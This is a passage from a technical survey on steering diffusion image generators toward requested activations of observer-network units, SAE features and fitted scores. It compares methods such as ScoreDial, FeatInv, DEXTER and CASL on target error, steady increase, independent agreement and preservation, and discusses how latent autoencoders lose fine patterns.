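Here f is the CLIP score and η is its weight. Across four pictures, the CLIP score rose from 4.2 to 40.8 and the content changed greatly, while the feature's activation stayed between 16.1 and 17.7. Zhou and colleagues warn that the added description can hide what the feature represents. For controlling pictures, though, the result is encouraging, because it suggests that a picture can meet many other requests while one activation is held nearly constant.

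### Guidance by the generator's own activations

The loss can also use activations inside the generator, which is called self-guidance. For example, the cross-attention weights for the word "dog" show which image positions draw on that word. If a fifth of the weight is in column 4 and the rest is in column 9, the weighted average column is 0.2 × 4 + 0.8 × 9 = 8. To move the dog to column 12, the program can change the noisy sample to reduce the squared distance from that column, which starts at (8 − 12)² = 16.

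Self-guidance differs from direct intervention even when both target the same activation. Direct intervention edits one layer and leaves the earlier layers unchanged. Self-guidance changes the sample from which the network computes all its activations, so they stay consistent with each other. It also needs no clean-image estimate, because the generator's units take the noisy sample as input. However, it requires backpropagation, and the activation describes only the current step.

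*Mid-U Guidance*, an article from the machine-learning tools company Weights & Biases, uses the generator's activations to save computation. It trains a small network to predict people's aesthetic ratings from the output of the bottleneck in Stable Diffusion 2.1's U-Net, an 8 by 8 grid of vectors with 1,280 numbers each. The gradient then passes only through this small network and the first half of the U-Net, not through the decoder or a large observer.

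The small network learned from 128,000 rated images, some with added noise. In an informal test, the article author's family members preferred guided pictures to unguided ones about 70 percent of the time, but the preference disappeared when the guidance was weak. The same approach could target an observer's unit if a small network learned to predict that unit's activation from the bottleneck, but the guidance would be only as accurate as the prediction.

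### Latent images that maximise a generator's feature

In *Deep Dreams Are Made of This*, Szokalski and Modrzejewski use the gradient of a generator's SAE feature to optimise a clean latent image rather than to guide a sampling run. They pick one denoising step and adjust the latent until the feature is as active as possible at that step. They need the decoder only at the end, to show the result.

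They chose the steps by recording how often each feature was among the 20 most active at each step, then taking up to three peaks at least 100 steps apart. The optimisation started from an image made by adding the feature's direction during generation, and took 100 iterations, or about a minute per feature. In one version, they also added fresh noise to the latent image before each run of the network, matching the noise level for that step. This sometimes improved the result and sometimes made it worse.

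The activation they could reach varied greatly between steps. A feature for human figures peaked in three places (higher step numbers mean more noise):

| Step | Highest activation reached | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 621 | 6.7 | Human figure |
| 381 | 3.4 | Human figure |
| 121 | 1.8 | Plain picture similar to the starting one |

The feature's activation was highest at step 621, even though that was the step where it was least often among the most active features. A target of 5 would therefore be easy to reach at step 621 but might be impossible at the other two steps. The diagonal feature from the earlier example reached its maximum of 10.6 at step 301 and only 7 to 8 at its other peaks.

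Adding the diagonal feature's direction during generation produced only grey-beige pictures without clear diagonals. Szokalski and Modrzejewski conclude that such steering is less informative than optimisation. But their formula multiplies the feature's highest recorded activation by a strength, which they set to 500, so an extreme edit may explain the plain pictures.

### Searching for a prompt

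A program can also use the gradient to find a better prompt instead of changing the sample. In *DEXTER*, the language model BERT fills the gaps in a sentence such as "a picture of a …", and Stable Diffusion generates an image from the completed sentence. The program measures the activation of a unit in an image classifier and backpropagates through the classifier and Stable Diffusion to a few learned vectors that influence which words BERT fills in.

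The gradient was often too weak after such a long path, so the program stores the words that have given the best activations on average and also trains the vectors to make BERT output them again. On 30 ImageNet classes, the classifier recognised the intended class in 75.4 percent of the pictures made with the resulting prompts. The figure was 11.8 percent without the stored words and 64.7 percent with just the class name as the prompt.

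Most of the improvement over using the class name as the prompt came from classes for which the classifier relies on irrelevant context, such as the background. *DEXTER* raised the rate from 43.1 to 63.0 percent for these classes and from 86.4 to 87.9 percent for the others. The search takes about ten minutes per class, after which generating 100 pictures and a written report takes about 15 seconds. Because each picture also depends on the starting noise, a prompt suits a user who wants many pictures with a high average activation.

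Zhou and colleagues object that prompts are an information bottleneck, because words can't describe every feature. Let q be the distribution of pictures that some prompt produces, with an average activation of at least m, and let q_β be the tilted distribution with an average of exactly m. The equation used earlier to find the tilt then gives

KL(q‖p) ≥ KL(q_β‖p) + KL(q‖q_β)

The prompt's pictures therefore depart further from natural images than the tilted distribution does, by at least the divergence between the prompt's distribution and the tilted one. The same holds for any other distribution that meets the request, so this doesn't show that the extra departure is large. It may be small if a short phrase describes the feature well. In addition, EnergyDPS only approximates the tilted distribution.

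On a DINOv3 feature for wing-like patterns, the best picture from *DEXTER* reached an activation of 1.4, while the other methods reached about 15. DiffExplainer reached 16.5 by optimising prompt vectors that don't have to correspond to real words, so the text input can produce a high activation. *DEXTER* seems to have failed on this feature because it is restricted to real words or because its search is unstable. However, DiffExplainer's pictures often showed something different from what appears in the photographs that activate the feature.

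### Generators that take feature maps as input

A generator can also learn to produce an image from an observer's activations, so sampling needs no gradient. *FeatInv* (Neukirch, Vielhaben and Strodthoff, 2025) uses the observer's whole feature map, the grid of activation vectors from one layer. It trains an add-on that passes this map into a small, frozen version of Stable Diffusion. Training took 45 to 60 hours on two GPUs for each observer, and a different layer would also need a new add-on.

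A test of the method generated pictures from the feature maps of 10,000 photographs and ran the observer again on those pictures. The table shows the typical cosine similarity between the original and new activation vectors, and how often the observer's top classification stayed the same.

| Observer | Cosine similarity | Same top class |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | 0.40 | 63 percent |
| ConvNeXt | 0.61 | 76 percent |
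| SwinV2 | 0.57 | 81 percent |

The pictures usually preserve the content and layout, but not the exact activations. Even a similarity of 0.61 corresponds to an angle of about 52 degrees between the two vectors. Keeping the feature map's grid matters a lot. When Neukirch and colleagues averaged it over all positions, the similarity for ConvNeXt fell to 0.18 and the top class stayed the same in only 18 percent of cases.

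To weaken a concept, Neukirch and colleagues multiply its part of the feature map by 0.25. They then generate two pictures from the same noise, one from the original map and one from the edited map. For photographs of indigo buntings, which are small blue birds, this showed separately which areas depended on the sky, the bird's head and breast, and the branches. Weakening a concept worked better than strengthening it. They suspect that strengthened activations can be larger than any the add-on received in training.

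*FeatInv* also had difficulty with mixtures of two photographs' feature maps. The generated picture's map usually matched the requested map least closely when the two were mixed equally, perhaps because no natural picture has such a map. Guidance could in principle reduce these errors by measuring the activation at each step and correcting the sample, whereas *FeatInv* generates the picture without this check.

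## How closely the requested value is reached, and what else changes

A control method can be precise in four different ways, and it can succeed at one while failing at another:

1. Target error is the difference between the requested value and the activation measured on the finished picture. A small error is good.
2. Steady increase means that a higher request always produces a higher activation, or more of the property.
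3. Independent agreement means that a judge with no part in making the picture, such as a person or another network, also finds that the property has changed.
4. Preservation means that the rest of the picture stays the same.

Suppose a user editing an image of a dog requests fur activations of 2, 4 and 6 and gets 3, 5 and 7. The activation increases steadily, but it misses the target by 1 each time. Another method might reach exactly 2, 4 and 6 by adding a faint texture that only the observer network responds to, while people see no extra fur. A third might add the right amount of visible fur but turn the dog into a bear.

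Target error applies to each picture separately, since a method that aims only for an average can leave a wide spread.

### How ScoreDial corrects its error

ScoreDial, which Tang and colleagues presented in November 2026, is the most thorough test of target error so far. Its target is a regressor rather than a neuron. The regressor is a weighted sum of an observer network's outputs that predicts human ratings. The requested values ranged from 0.1 to 0.9 on a scale from 0 to 1. In the table, R² is the share of the variation in ratings that the regressor explains on pictures not used to fit it.

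| Property | Rated pictures | R² | Mean target error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slip resistance of tyre treads | 118 | 0.70 | 0.013 |
| Visual complexity of rooms | 100 | 0.61 | 0.007 |
| Appeal of food | 479 | 0.71 | 0.009 |
| Translucency of soap | 150 | 0.91 | 0.007 |

The largest mean error was 0.013, about 1.6 percent of the range's width of 0.8. The largest error on any of the 200 pictures was 0.033. The rank correlation between the requested value and the score was 0.980. This is the highest value possible in this test because ten pictures shared each request but had slightly different scores.

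ScoreDial combines two forms of control. The first, target conditioning, turns the requested value into a vector and feeds it to every block of Stable Diffusion 3.5, along with the step number and the prompt. Tang and colleagues trained this input together with a small add-on to the generator's weights, using pictures scored by the regressor. Target conditioning steers the generator towards the requested value but does not measure how close the picture comes to it.

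The second is guidance, which does check. At each guided step, the program does the following:

1. It decodes the clean-image estimate ẑ₀ and computes the error, which is the regressor's score minus the request.
2. It computes the gradient of the squared error with respect to ẑ₀ and scales it to length 1, which gives a direction g.
3. It replaces ẑ₀ with ẑ₀ − s · ‖ẑ₀‖ · g, where s = λ · |error| · (0.2 + 0.8σ) and σ is the noise level.

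The constant λ is 0 for the first fifth of the steps, 0.4 for the next three fifths and 0.05 for the last fifth. With λ = 0.4 and σ = 0.5, an error of 0.25 gives s = 0.06, so the estimate moves by 6 percent of its length. An error of 0.05 moves it by 1.2 percent. Scaling the gradient to length 1 stops the correction from shrinking near the target, and multiplying by the error makes it shrink again. The program runs each guided step twice, adding fresh noise in between. It doesn't backpropagate through the denoiser, which saves memory.

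Removing the error from the formula for s raised the mean target error to between 0.067 and 0.082. Using the raw gradient instead of the scaled one, or conditioning without guidance, raised it to about 0.2. Writing the number into the prompt gave a mean error between 0.26 and 0.39, and the scores had almost no correlation with the requested values.

### Accurate scores with little visible change

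Guidance follows the regressor's gradient, so a low target error could come from image changes that affect only that regressor's score. Tang and colleagues therefore fitted a second regressor, the auditor, to the same ratings but on a different observer network, SigLIP. They generated images from the same noise for requested values of 0.1 and 0.9, and measured how much the auditor's score rose from the lower request to the higher one.

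The tests also covered two existing guidance methods, MPGD-flow and UG-flow. MPGD-flow uses a fixed guidance strength and, like ScoreDial, doesn't backpropagate through the denoiser, whereas UG-flow does. The last four columns show the rise in the auditor's score.

| Method | Mean target error | Tyres | Rooms | Food | Soap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number in the prompt | 0.260 to 0.391 | −0.014 | 0.001 | −0.017 | 0.027 |
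| MPGD-flow | 0.003 to 0.024 | −0.021 | 0.055 | 0.124 | 0.078 |
| UG-flow | 0.179 to 0.187 | 0.096 | 0.185 | 0.076 | 0.312 |
| ScoreDial, guidance only | 0.008 to 0.015 | 0.041 | 0.160 | 0.090 | 0.114 |
| ScoreDial, conditioning only | 0.159 to 0.241 | 0.184 | 0.295 | 0.079 | 0.465 |
| ScoreDial | 0.007 to 0.013 | 0.285 | 0.410 | 0.187 | 0.452 |

On tyres, MPGD-flow had a lower target error than ScoreDial (0.003 against 0.013), but the auditor's score for slip resistance did not increase. ScoreDial without conditioning was almost as accurate as the full method, but the auditor's score rose only 14 to 48 percent as far. Conditioning seems to produce most of the real change, and guidance then removes the remaining error. A stronger setting of MPGD-flow generally moved the auditor's score further, but still less than ScoreDial did, and its target error grew to between 0.07 and 0.13.

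The auditor was trained on the same ratings, so it shares any mistakes in them. For rooms and food, ScoreDial's regressor uses CLIP, which is similar to SigLIP, so the two networks may share some weaknesses. The results also varied between starting noises. On tyres, the rise had a mean of 0.285 and a standard deviation of 0.209, so some tyre sequences probably changed very little.

Human judgements support the result for tyres and soap. Fifteen people per property rated 40 ScoreDial pictures without seeing the requested values. Those values explained 67 percent of the variation in the average ratings for tyres and 79 percent for soap. When people compared two sequences with rising requested values, they chose ScoreDial's as the clearer progression at least 84 percent of the time. Tang and colleagues did not run these studies for rooms or food, and the auditor's score rose least for food.

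They also didn't measure how much else in the picture changed. In their room example, UG-flow's picture went from a washbasin to a kitchen to a living room as the requested complexity rose, while ScoreDial kept the same room and changed its complexity. Generating a picture took 29.5 seconds with ScoreDial, 16.6 with MPGD-flow and 5.5 with the prompt alone.

### What ScoreDial suggests about neurons

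The guidance in ScoreDial needs only a number that a network computes from the picture and the gradient of that number. A neuron in an observer network provides both. Training the conditioning would also be easier, because running the observer on a picture gives the neuron's activation without human ratings. A similarly low target error therefore seems plausible for a neuron whose activation varies smoothly over ordinary pictures.

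The inference is weaker for SAE features. An inactive feature may have no gradient to follow, and TopK sets all but the k largest activations to zero, which could make some low values impossible to reach.

Given the auditor results, a user who wants more fur can't rely on the target error of a "fur neuron" alone. Neurons have no ratings to fit an auditor to, so people or a second network trained to recognise fur would have to check the images.

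### Matching a whole activation vector

*FeatInv*, described in the previous section, generates a picture from an observer's activations without checking whether the picture reproduces them. Shirahama, Yamashita and colleagues (2025) added this check in *Feature Space Analysis by Guided Diffusion Model*. They recorded an observer's activation vector for a real photograph, then ran Stable Diffusion 1.4 with an empty prompt. At each step, they guided generation to reduce the squared distance between that vector and the observer's vector for the current estimate of the clean image.

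The procedure repeats each of the first five steps 1,000 times, because the early steps settle the layout, and each of the other 995 steps eight times. This takes nearly 13,000 gradient calculations and about two and a half hours per picture. The table shows average squared distances from the requested vector for 200 photographs. RCDM is a generator trained to take ResNet50's activation vector as input, and it does not check its pictures against the requested vector.

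| Picture | CLIP | ResNet50 |
|---|---|---|
| Closest picture during guidance | 0.076 | 8.6 |
| Final picture from guidance | 0.253 | 24.4 |
| Nearest other photograph in the dataset | 1.27 | 70.7 |
| RCDM | – | 277.2 |

Checking the guided pictures and keeping the closest one helps. That picture was nearer to the request than any other photograph in the dataset in all 200 cases for CLIP and in 195 for ResNet50. The final picture was about three times as far from the request in squared distance, because the last steps added detail that changed the activations. Shirahama and colleagues suspect that their constant guidance strength caused this.

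CLIP's vectors for a sample of photographs had an average length of 2.08. A squared distance of 0.076 is a distance of 0.28, or about 13 percent of that length, and the distance for the final pictures was about 24 percent. ResNet50's vector has 2,048 neurons, so a squared distance of 8.6 corresponds to a typical error of 0.065 per neuron. The typical error is 0.11 for the final picture and 0.19 for the nearest photograph. These per-neuron figures may be the closest available measure of how well individual neurons match their target values, but they are averages over the whole vector, and a particular neuron could be much further off.

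A close match to the requested vector didn't guarantee a good picture. Three students scored each picture against the original photograph on a scale from 1 to 4. For CLIP, the average score was about 2.5, and the students could recognise the main objects in roughly 90 percent of cases. One picture of a grey fox was unrecognisable even though its vector was very close to the requested one.

The method can also do poorly when no natural picture has the requested activations. CLIP's caption vectors are about five times as long as its picture vectors and lie in a different region. When Shirahama and colleagues requested a caption's vector, the average squared distance was 66.3. Shortening the caption vectors to the length of a typical picture vector reduced this to 2.48, but the pictures still looked very different from the photographs the captions described. Requests for 0.8 or 1.2 times the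 vector of a real photograph worked much better.

### Different pictures with the same activation

Wang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering Semantic Selectivity of Latent Groups in Higher Visual Cortex*, object to steering by matching an encoder's output. The encoder can assign similar values to visually different pictures, so a picture can match the requested values without showing the intended change.

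MIG-Vis starts from recordings of neurons in the visual cortex of two macaques. A small network summarises the recordings as 24 numbers in four groups, including one for an object's pose and one for its category. MIG-Vis raises or lowers all the numbers in a group and edits a picture to match. To guide the edit, it trains another network to tell a picture's own group values from those of unrelated pictures, and follows the gradient of that network's score. This approximately maximises the mutual information between the picture and the values, a measure of how much knowing one reduces uncertainty about the other.

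A comparison method used an encoder trained to predict the group values from a picture, and guided the picture until the prediction matched the requested values. It rotated faces moderately well, but its category changes were inconsistent or unrealistic.

The objection is sound in principle, but the experiment is weak evidence for it. Wang, Yu and colleagues compared the methods by eye, using a face as the starting picture, and did not report target error. MIG-Vis also follows the gradient of a single network, so it could have the same weakness. ScoreDial's auditor provides stronger evidence because it measured accurate scores and small changes in the same pictures.

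Recordings from real neurons also show that different images can produce the same estimated response. *On the Level Sets and Invariance of Neural Tuning Landscapes* (2022) describes experiments that showed subjects a smoothly varying set of generated images and recorded the response of one site in the visual cortex to each. The researchers then drew contour lines through the set at 21 response levels, like lines of equal height on a map. Some contours formed closed loops, along which the image changed while the estimated response stayed the same. The researchers chose the levels after the recording, so the experiments did not test whether an image could reach a level requested in advance.

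### Steady increase without a target value

Many methods offer a strength setting instead of a target value. The user can turn it up or down but doesn't know in advance what activation it will produce.

In *Activation Steering with a Feedback Controller*, Nguyen, Vu and colleagues (2025) apply ideas from control engineering to direct intervention. They define the error at each layer as the difference between the average activations on prompts with a concept and on prompts without it. They show that ordinary steering, which adds a multiple of this difference, generally leaves some error because each layer can introduce a new disturbance.

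Suppose steering removes half of the error at each layer and the layer then adds 0.2. An error of 1 becomes 0.7, then 0.55, and settles at 0.4, where the 0.2 that steering removes equals the 0.2 that the layer adds. Nguyen and colleagues therefore add two more terms to the steering vector u at layer k:

u(k) = K₁ · r(k) + K₂ · (r(0) + … + r(k − 1)) + K₃ · (r(k) − r(k − 1))

Here r(k) is the error, and K₁, K₂ and K₃ are constants. The second term keeps growing while an error remains, so in the example it could grow to 0.2 and cancel the disturbance completely. The second term tends to overshoot, and the third reduces this by responding to how fast the error changes. In a language model, the second term brought the measured error close to zero, while ordinary steering left it at a constant level.

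The method uses feedback only to prepare the steering vectors, based on averages over training prompts. The vectors are fixed during generation, so unlike ScoreDial, the method can't correct individual pictures.

Nguyen and colleagues steered the image generator FLUX.1 Schnell towards a cyberpunk or steampunk style on 512 prompts. As the strength rose from 0 to 1, a CLIP classifier detected the style more often, and the pictures matched their original prompts less closely. At strengths between 0.4 and 0.8, the new method produced more of the style than ordinary steering, with a slightly worse match to the prompt. They do not report how much of the activation error remained in FLUX.

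In *SteeringDiffusion*, Wu and Summa (2026) measured the increase in more detail. They trained a small module that converts the prompt into 16 numbers, which scale and shift the activations in nine blocks of Stable Diffusion 1.5. A strength s multiplies the whole change, and a schedule keeps it small in the early steps to protect the layout. At s = 0, the generator works exactly as before.

They compared the module with LoRA, a common add-on to a generator's weights that also has a strength setting. "Style gain" is the rise in CLIP similarity to a set of Art Nouveau pictures. The LoRA column gives its style gain at the strength where its pictures stayed about as similar to the unedited ones as the module's did.

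| Strength s | Similarity to the unedited picture | Style gain | Style gain with LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.974 | 0.0125 | 0.0094 |
| 1.0 | 0.931 | 0.0240 | 0.0170 |
| 1.5 | 0.867 | 0.0449 | 0.0249 |

In all four styles tested, each of six increases in strength raised the average style gain and lowered similarity to the unedited picture, so their rank correlations with strength were 1 and −1, respectively. With LoRA, the style gain started to fall at high strengths.

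A perfect rank correlation does not mean that equal increases in s add equal amounts of style. Raising s from 1.0 to 1.5 added almost twice as much style as raising it from 0.5 to 1.0. The correlations also describe averages over many prompts, so the style could still weaken in some pictures as s increases. Wu and Summa used CLIP both for the text vectors that control the module and for most of the measurements, and they did not run a human study.

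### Measuring unwanted changes

In these two studies, every increase in style came with a loss of the original content, so it makes sense to measure both. *CASL* introduces the Editing Precision Ratio, which divides the average change in the target attribute by the average change in all other attributes. Classifiers score the attributes before and after the edit. If the score for smiling changes by 4 and the other scores change by 1 on average, the ratio is 4.

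The method links SAE features to named concepts. It trains an SAE on a face generator's bottleneck, then uses labelled descriptions and CLIP to learn how each feature should change the activations to produce, for example, a smile. The test used the best feature for each attribute on 32 photographs. To edit a photograph, the program first works backwards to the noise that would generate it. This step causes small changes even without an edit, and the "No edit" column shows the ratio for these changes alone.

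| Attribute | No edit | Best competing method | *CASL* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smiling | 0.68 | 3.36 | 4.47 |
| Big nose | 0.21 | 1.04 | 1.06 |
| Young | 0.77 | 1.69 | 1.82 |
| Beard | 0.76 | 2.06 | 2.16 |
| Blond hair | 0.11 | 1.30 | 1.39 |

The lead is large only for smiling. The standard deviations for *CASL* range from 0.6 to 2.3, so the smaller leads could easily be due to chance. For big noses, a ratio of 1.06 means the nose score changed barely more than the average unrelated score.

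The edits also made the people in the photographs harder to recognise. Similarity to the originals, measured by a face-recognition network, was 0.94 for the unedited reconstructions, 0.39 after the youth edit and 0.57 after the smiling edit.

The ratio is an imperfect measure of control. An edit that changes the target by 0.4 and the other attributes by 0.1 also scores 4, although it may be barely visible. The ratio doesn't account for the direction of the change, so an edit that produced a frown instead of a smile could score just as well. Expanding the list of other attributes to include ones that rarely change would raise the ratio without improving the edit.

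Still, the ratio shows how side effects grow. With one feature, it stayed nearly constant as the strength increased, so doubling the intended change roughly doubled the unwanted ones. With several features, the ratio fell as the strength increased.

Methods can also be compared by how much of the requested property each achieves for the same amount of change to the image. *Interpreting Diffusion Model Activations in Natural Language* (2026) does this for eight attributes in Stable Diffusion 3.5, and the tests on RIEBench did the same, using LPIPS distance to measure the change. Fixing the amount of change avoids rewarding edits that do almost nothing.

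### What is missing for neurons and SAE features

No study discussed here tests a series of requested values for a single neuron or SAE feature and reports the activations the finished pictures produce. Interpretability research, including *DEXTER* and the work of Szokalski and Modrzejewski, mostly looks for the highest activation. Work on steering, such as that of Xu and colleagues, usually measures the effect on the picture with CLIP or a similar network and doesn't measure the feature's activation afterward.

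The closest direct measurement comes from Gu and colleagues, who fed their edited pictures back into the observer. In one test, changing the patch vectors without restricting the change to SAE feature directions raised or lowered a target feature of the whole picture by 180.9 inside the observer, but by only 28.7 when the observer processed the decoded picture, a loss of about 84 percent. Edits along SAE feature directions lost a smaller share of their effect and altered the picture far less. Gu and colleagues did not set a target value for either kind of edit, so the test shows how much of a change remains after decoding but not how accurately a user could set the feature.

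*Structured Visual Landscape* (Zhao and Wang, 2026) raised and lowered the activations of single units in two vision networks and of regions in the human visual cortex. Its method, Vis-Lens, learns a compressed version of CLIP's image vectors in which images that produce high activations gather around one centre and images that produce low activations gather around another. To raise the activation, Vis-Lens moves an image's vector towards the "high" centre, and Stable Diffusion 1.5 generates a new image from the result.

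A predictor that doesn't use CLIP estimated that activation moved in the intended direction in all seven brain regions of the main test, whether the goal was to raise or lower it. An earlier method, which uses a single direction for both goals, raised the predicted activation in four regions where it should have lowered it. A predictor fitted to another person's brain gave broadly similar results. This is good evidence that independent predictors agree, although nobody was scanned while viewing the new pictures. The user can choose how far to move towards a centre but can't set a target activation.

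The next table sorts the main results by the four senses of precision.

| Study | What it controls | Target error | Steady increase | Independent agreement | Preservation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tang and colleagues | Score fitted to ratings | At most 0.013 on a range of 0.8 | Best possible rank correlation | Second regressor, people | Examples only |
| Shirahama and colleagues | Whole activation vector | About 13 percent for CLIP, 24 percent in the final picture | Not tested | People recognised most main objects | Not applicable |
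| Nguyen and colleagues | Average activations for a style | Not reported for FLUX | Yes, on average | CLIP classifier | Match to prompt falls |
| Wu and Summa | Strength of a style | No target value | Yes, on average | CLIP only | Similarity falls to 0.867 at s = 1.5 |
| *CASL* | One SAE feature | No target value | Intended and unwanted changes grow together | Attribute classifiers | Ratio of 1.06 to 4.47 |
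| Zhao and Wang | Single units and brain regions | No target value | Correct direction in seven regions | Separate predictor, for brain regions | Similarity to the original, for network units |
| Gu and colleagues | SAE features of an observer | No target value | Not tested | Not tested | Smaller changes with SAE directions |

The table reports target error only for a fitted score and for whole vectors. Even less is known about target error for SAE features inside a generator, whose activations also depend on the denoising step. None of the studies in the table measures both target error and preservation, so it is unclear how much more of a picture changes when a user requests an exact value instead of a rough one.

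## What the compressed latent image leaves out

A method can aim for an exact activation and still miss it because the generator can't draw the pattern the unit responds to. Latent generators such as Stable Diffusion are prone to this, since every picture they make comes out of an image autoencoder's decoder. The argument has four steps:

1. Some units in observer networks respond to fine patterns, which repeat every few pixels, or to faint ones, which barely change the brightness.
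2. An image autoencoder has to fit a picture into far fewer numbers (48 times fewer in Stable Diffusion), and its training rewards overall likeness. It can drop such a pattern at little cost.
3. A round trip, which means encoding a picture and decoding it again, can then lower the unit's activation even though people see no difference.
4. Guidance in a latent generator changes only the latent image. If no realistic latent image decodes to the pattern, guidance can't produce it.

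Step 4 doesn't follow from step 3 alone. Generating a picture doesn't involve the encoder, so the decoder may be able to draw a pattern that the encoder discards. Three different causes can keep a unit below its target:

| Cause | What happens | What guidance can do |
|---|---|---|
| Encoder loss | Pictures with and without the pattern get the same latent image | It may still work if the decoder can draw the pattern, but the diffusion model never learned where the pattern belongs |
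| Decoder limit | No latent image in the normal range decodes to the pattern | Nothing |
| Rarity | Some latent images decode to the pattern, but the diffusion model hardly ever produces them | Stronger guidance can help, but makes the picture less natural |

### A checkerboard in an 8 by 8 block

Suppose an encoder divides a greyscale picture into blocks of 8 by 8 pixels and stores only the mean brightness of each block, and the decoder fills each block with its mean. A unit has 64 weights, one per pixel, which alternate between 1/8 and −1/8 like the squares of a checkerboard. If the pixels alternate in the same way between 0.1 above and 0.1 below the mean, the activation is 64 × 1/8 × 0.1 = 0.8. The mean contributes nothing because the weights add up to zero.

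The block's latent image is a single number z, and every decoded pixel equals z, so the block is a uniform grey after the round trip. The activation is z times the sum of the weights. Because the weights sum to 0, the activation is 0 for every z, and so is its gradient with respect to z. If a user requests an activation of 0.8, the squared error stays at 0.64 and guidance cannot reduce it. In a generator that works on pixels, the gradient would be the checkerboard, and a step along it would raise the activation.

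The pixel error doesn't show how much the loss affects the unit's activation. Making the whole block 0.1 brighter changes each pixel as much as the checkerboard does, but leaves the activation at 0.

Now suppose the latent image also stores a number k for the strength of the checkerboard, where k = 1 stands for the pattern above. The outcome then depends on the decoder:

| Latent image | Decoder | Activation after the round trip | Gradient with respect to k |
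|---|---|---|---|
| Mean only | Draws the mean | 0 | – |
| Mean and k | Ignores k | 0 | 0 |
| Mean and k | Draws the checkerboard at a tenth of its strength | 0.08 | 0.08 |
| Mean and k | Draws the checkerboard at full strength | 0.8 | 0.8 |

With the weak decoder, an activation of 0.8 requires k = 10. Most latent values in Stable Diffusion lie between −3 and 3, and Szokalski and Modrzejewski explain that values outside this range decode to oversaturated, overexposed pictures. The target would therefore be out of reach in practice, even though the gradient isn't zero. With the full-strength decoder, the only possible problem is that the diffusion model will seldom produce a k near 1 by itself if hardly any training pictures contain a checkerboard.

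### How real autoencoders differ from the example

Stable Diffusion's encoder compresses the 192 colour values in each 8 by 8 pixel block into four numbers. The encoder is nonlinear, and the four numbers also depend on the surrounding pixels, so a pattern is more likely to weaken or change than to vanish. Training with an adversarial loss also makes the decoder more likely to fill in plausible texture, so a woven fabric may still look woven but have its threads in slightly different places. In the example, moving the checkerboard by one pixel would change the activation from 0.8 to −0.8. Units that combine many positions should be less sensitive to such shifts.

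The rest of the picture can also affect how the encoder handles a pattern. In *Toward Diffusible High-Dimensional Latent Spaces*, Lai, Wang and colleagues (2025) studied an autoencoder called DC-AE, which shrinks height and width by a factor of 32 and keeps 128 numbers per position. They blurred photographs to different degrees before encoding them and measured the fine variation in the latent images. Less blur meant more fine variation up to a point, but the unblurred photographs, which contained the finest detail, produced less fine variation than slightly blurred ones. Lai and colleagues suspect that the encoder represents the finest patterns as coarser ones, which then use up capacity.

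The decoder relies heavily on fine variation in the latent image to restore details. Training on these latent images therefore exposes a diffusion model to too little of this variation. When Lai and colleagues began the training with slightly blurred photographs, the FID of the generated pictures improved by 4.42 on one version of DC-AE. The autoencoder did not change, so part of the problem was in the diffusion model.

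Storing more numbers in the latent image helps only if the diffusion model learns to produce them. *DA-VAE* (2026) adds "detail" channels to a latent image. With the correct values in these channels, reconstructions of ImageNet photographs had an average LPIPS distance of 0.12 from the originals. Setting the channels to zero raised this to 0.25 and gave believable pictures with soft edges and no fine texture. Random values raised it to 0.30 and could ruin the picture. A generator that gets the basic channels right but the detail channels wrong will therefore still fail to draw fine patterns.

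### What training for likeness neglects

Balestriero and LeCun (2024) support the claim that autoencoders neglect useful patterns in *Learning by Reconstruction Produces Uninformative Features For Perception*. They took small photographs from the TinyImageNet dataset and ranked the directions of pixel variation by the share of the total variance each one explains. An autoencoder with a linear encoder and decoder minimises its squared error by keeping the top directions. A classifier trained and tested on the top directions, which explain 90 percent of the variance, was right 45 percent of the time. One that used only the bottom directions, which explain 20 percent, was right 55 percent of the time.

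The reconstruction error is also a poor measure of what an autoencoder has kept. In another test, autoencoders had the same error, but classification accuracy using their features ranged from 50 to almost 90 percent on ten ImageNet classes.

Stable Diffusion's autoencoder should preserve visual patterns better than one trained on squared error alone, because its perceptual loss penalizes changes to patterns that one particular vision network responds to. A unit in DINOv3 or CLIP may respond to other patterns, which this loss doesn't protect as well.

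An older experiment separates the information lost in the encoder from the limits of the decoder. In *What do Deep Networks Like to See?*, Palacio, Folz and colleagues (2018) passed photographs through an autoencoder before giving them to five classifiers, whose accuracy fell by 1.2 to 3.8 percentage points. They then retrained only the decoder, using the gradient of one classifier's error.

| Classifier | Original photographs | After a round trip | With the retrained decoder |
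|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 71.4 | 67.6 | 71.7 |
| ResNet-50 | 74.0 | 71.2 | 74.9 |
| Inception v3 | 77.1 | 74.4 | 76.7 |

The encoder was unchanged, so enough information had survived encoding for the decoder to restore most or all of the accuracy. But this autoencoder also passes the decoder the locations of the encoder's strongest activations, so it probably keeps more fine detail than a compact latent image does.

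A retrained decoder doesn't necessarily restore the original patterns, either. The decoder retrained for ResNet-50 covered its pictures with checkerboard artefacts. VGG-16 classified only 7.1 percent of these pictures correctly, compared with about 71 percent of the original photographs. Retraining a decoder to reach a higher activation could therefore produce patterns that only the targeted network responds to.

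*It's Not Too Late to Boost Your Latents* (2026) applies a related idea to current generators. It keeps the latent images of Stable Diffusion's autoencoder but trains a new decoder that also receives information derived from DINOv2, and it reports better pictures with six generators. This suggests that picture quality is partly limited by the standard decoder. Because the new decoder has an extra input, though, the improvement doesn't show how much detail the latent images already contained.

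### Fine detail in generated pictures

*Adversarial Training for Pixel Diffusion* (Lin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measures a decoder's limits most directly. The researchers made equally large changes to the direct outputs of two kinds of generator, pixels for one and PixArt-α's latent image for the other, and measured how much fine detail changed in the finished picture. The response was 3.5 to 11 times weaker through PixArt-α's decoder. The decoder therefore weakens the gradient for fine patterns without blocking it, much like the weak decoder in the checkerboard example.

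They also measured how much pictures vary in brightness at different spatial frequencies. In photographs, the power P at frequency f falls roughly as

P(f) ∝ 1 / f^α

A larger α means less fine detail. With α = 2.19, for example, doubling the frequency divides the power by 2^2.19 ≈ 4.6. The other generators were SANA, which also uses latent images, and DeCo, which works directly on pixels.

| Pictures | α | Drop in power when the frequency doubles |
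|---|---|---|
| Real photographs | 2.19 | 4.6 times |
| Real photographs after a round trip | 2.48 | 5.6 times |
| SANA | 2.54 | 5.8 times |
| DeCo | 2.59 | 6.0 times |
| PixArt-α | 2.72 | 6.6 times |

The round trip through the autoencoder removed about 37 percent of the power at high frequencies (0.2 on a base-10 logarithmic scale). It raised α by 0.29, while α is 0.53 higher for PixArt's pictures than for real photographs. By this rough calculation, the autoencoder accounts for about half of PixArt's lack of detail and the diffusion model for the rest.

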